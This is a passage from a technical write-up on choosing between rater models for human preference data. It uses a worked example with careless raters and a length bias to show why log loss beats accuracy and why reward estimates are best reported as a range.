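3. Fit the same models to the real comparisons, holding out some judgements by known raters, some raters entirely and some prompts entirely.
4. Compare log loss on the held-out data, with error bars that allow for correlation within raters. Then check calibration, especially where the models predict lopsided results.
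5. Let each surviving model pick the best of many answers to the same prompts, and list the prompts on which the picks differ.
6. Collect outside evidence on those prompts, such as expert checks, and report the range of scores that remains.

Accuracy can't replace log loss in step 4. Suppose answer B is longer than answer A but one point worse. Half the raters click at random. The other half overrate the longer answer by three points, so they pick B 88.1% of the time. The table compares three models of this crowd, assuming enough data to learn which raters are careless.

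| Rater model | Accuracy | Log loss | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 69.0% | 0.619 | 0.8 |
| Separate reliabilities | 69.0% | 0.529 | 2 |
| Separate reliabilities and a three-point length bias | 69.0% | 0.529 | −1 |

All three models predict that B will win, so they have the same accuracy. Log loss rules out plain Bradley–Terry after about 80 independent held-out comparisons. It can't distinguish the other two models, however many comparisons the developer collects, even though they recommend opposite answers.

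A single reward for B would hide that disagreement. An honest report would include both results, with B ahead of A by 2 points if the extra length is worth what raters think it is, and behind by 1 point if they overrate it by 3 points. Expert judgements of A and B could narrow this range, provided the experts don't overrate length too.
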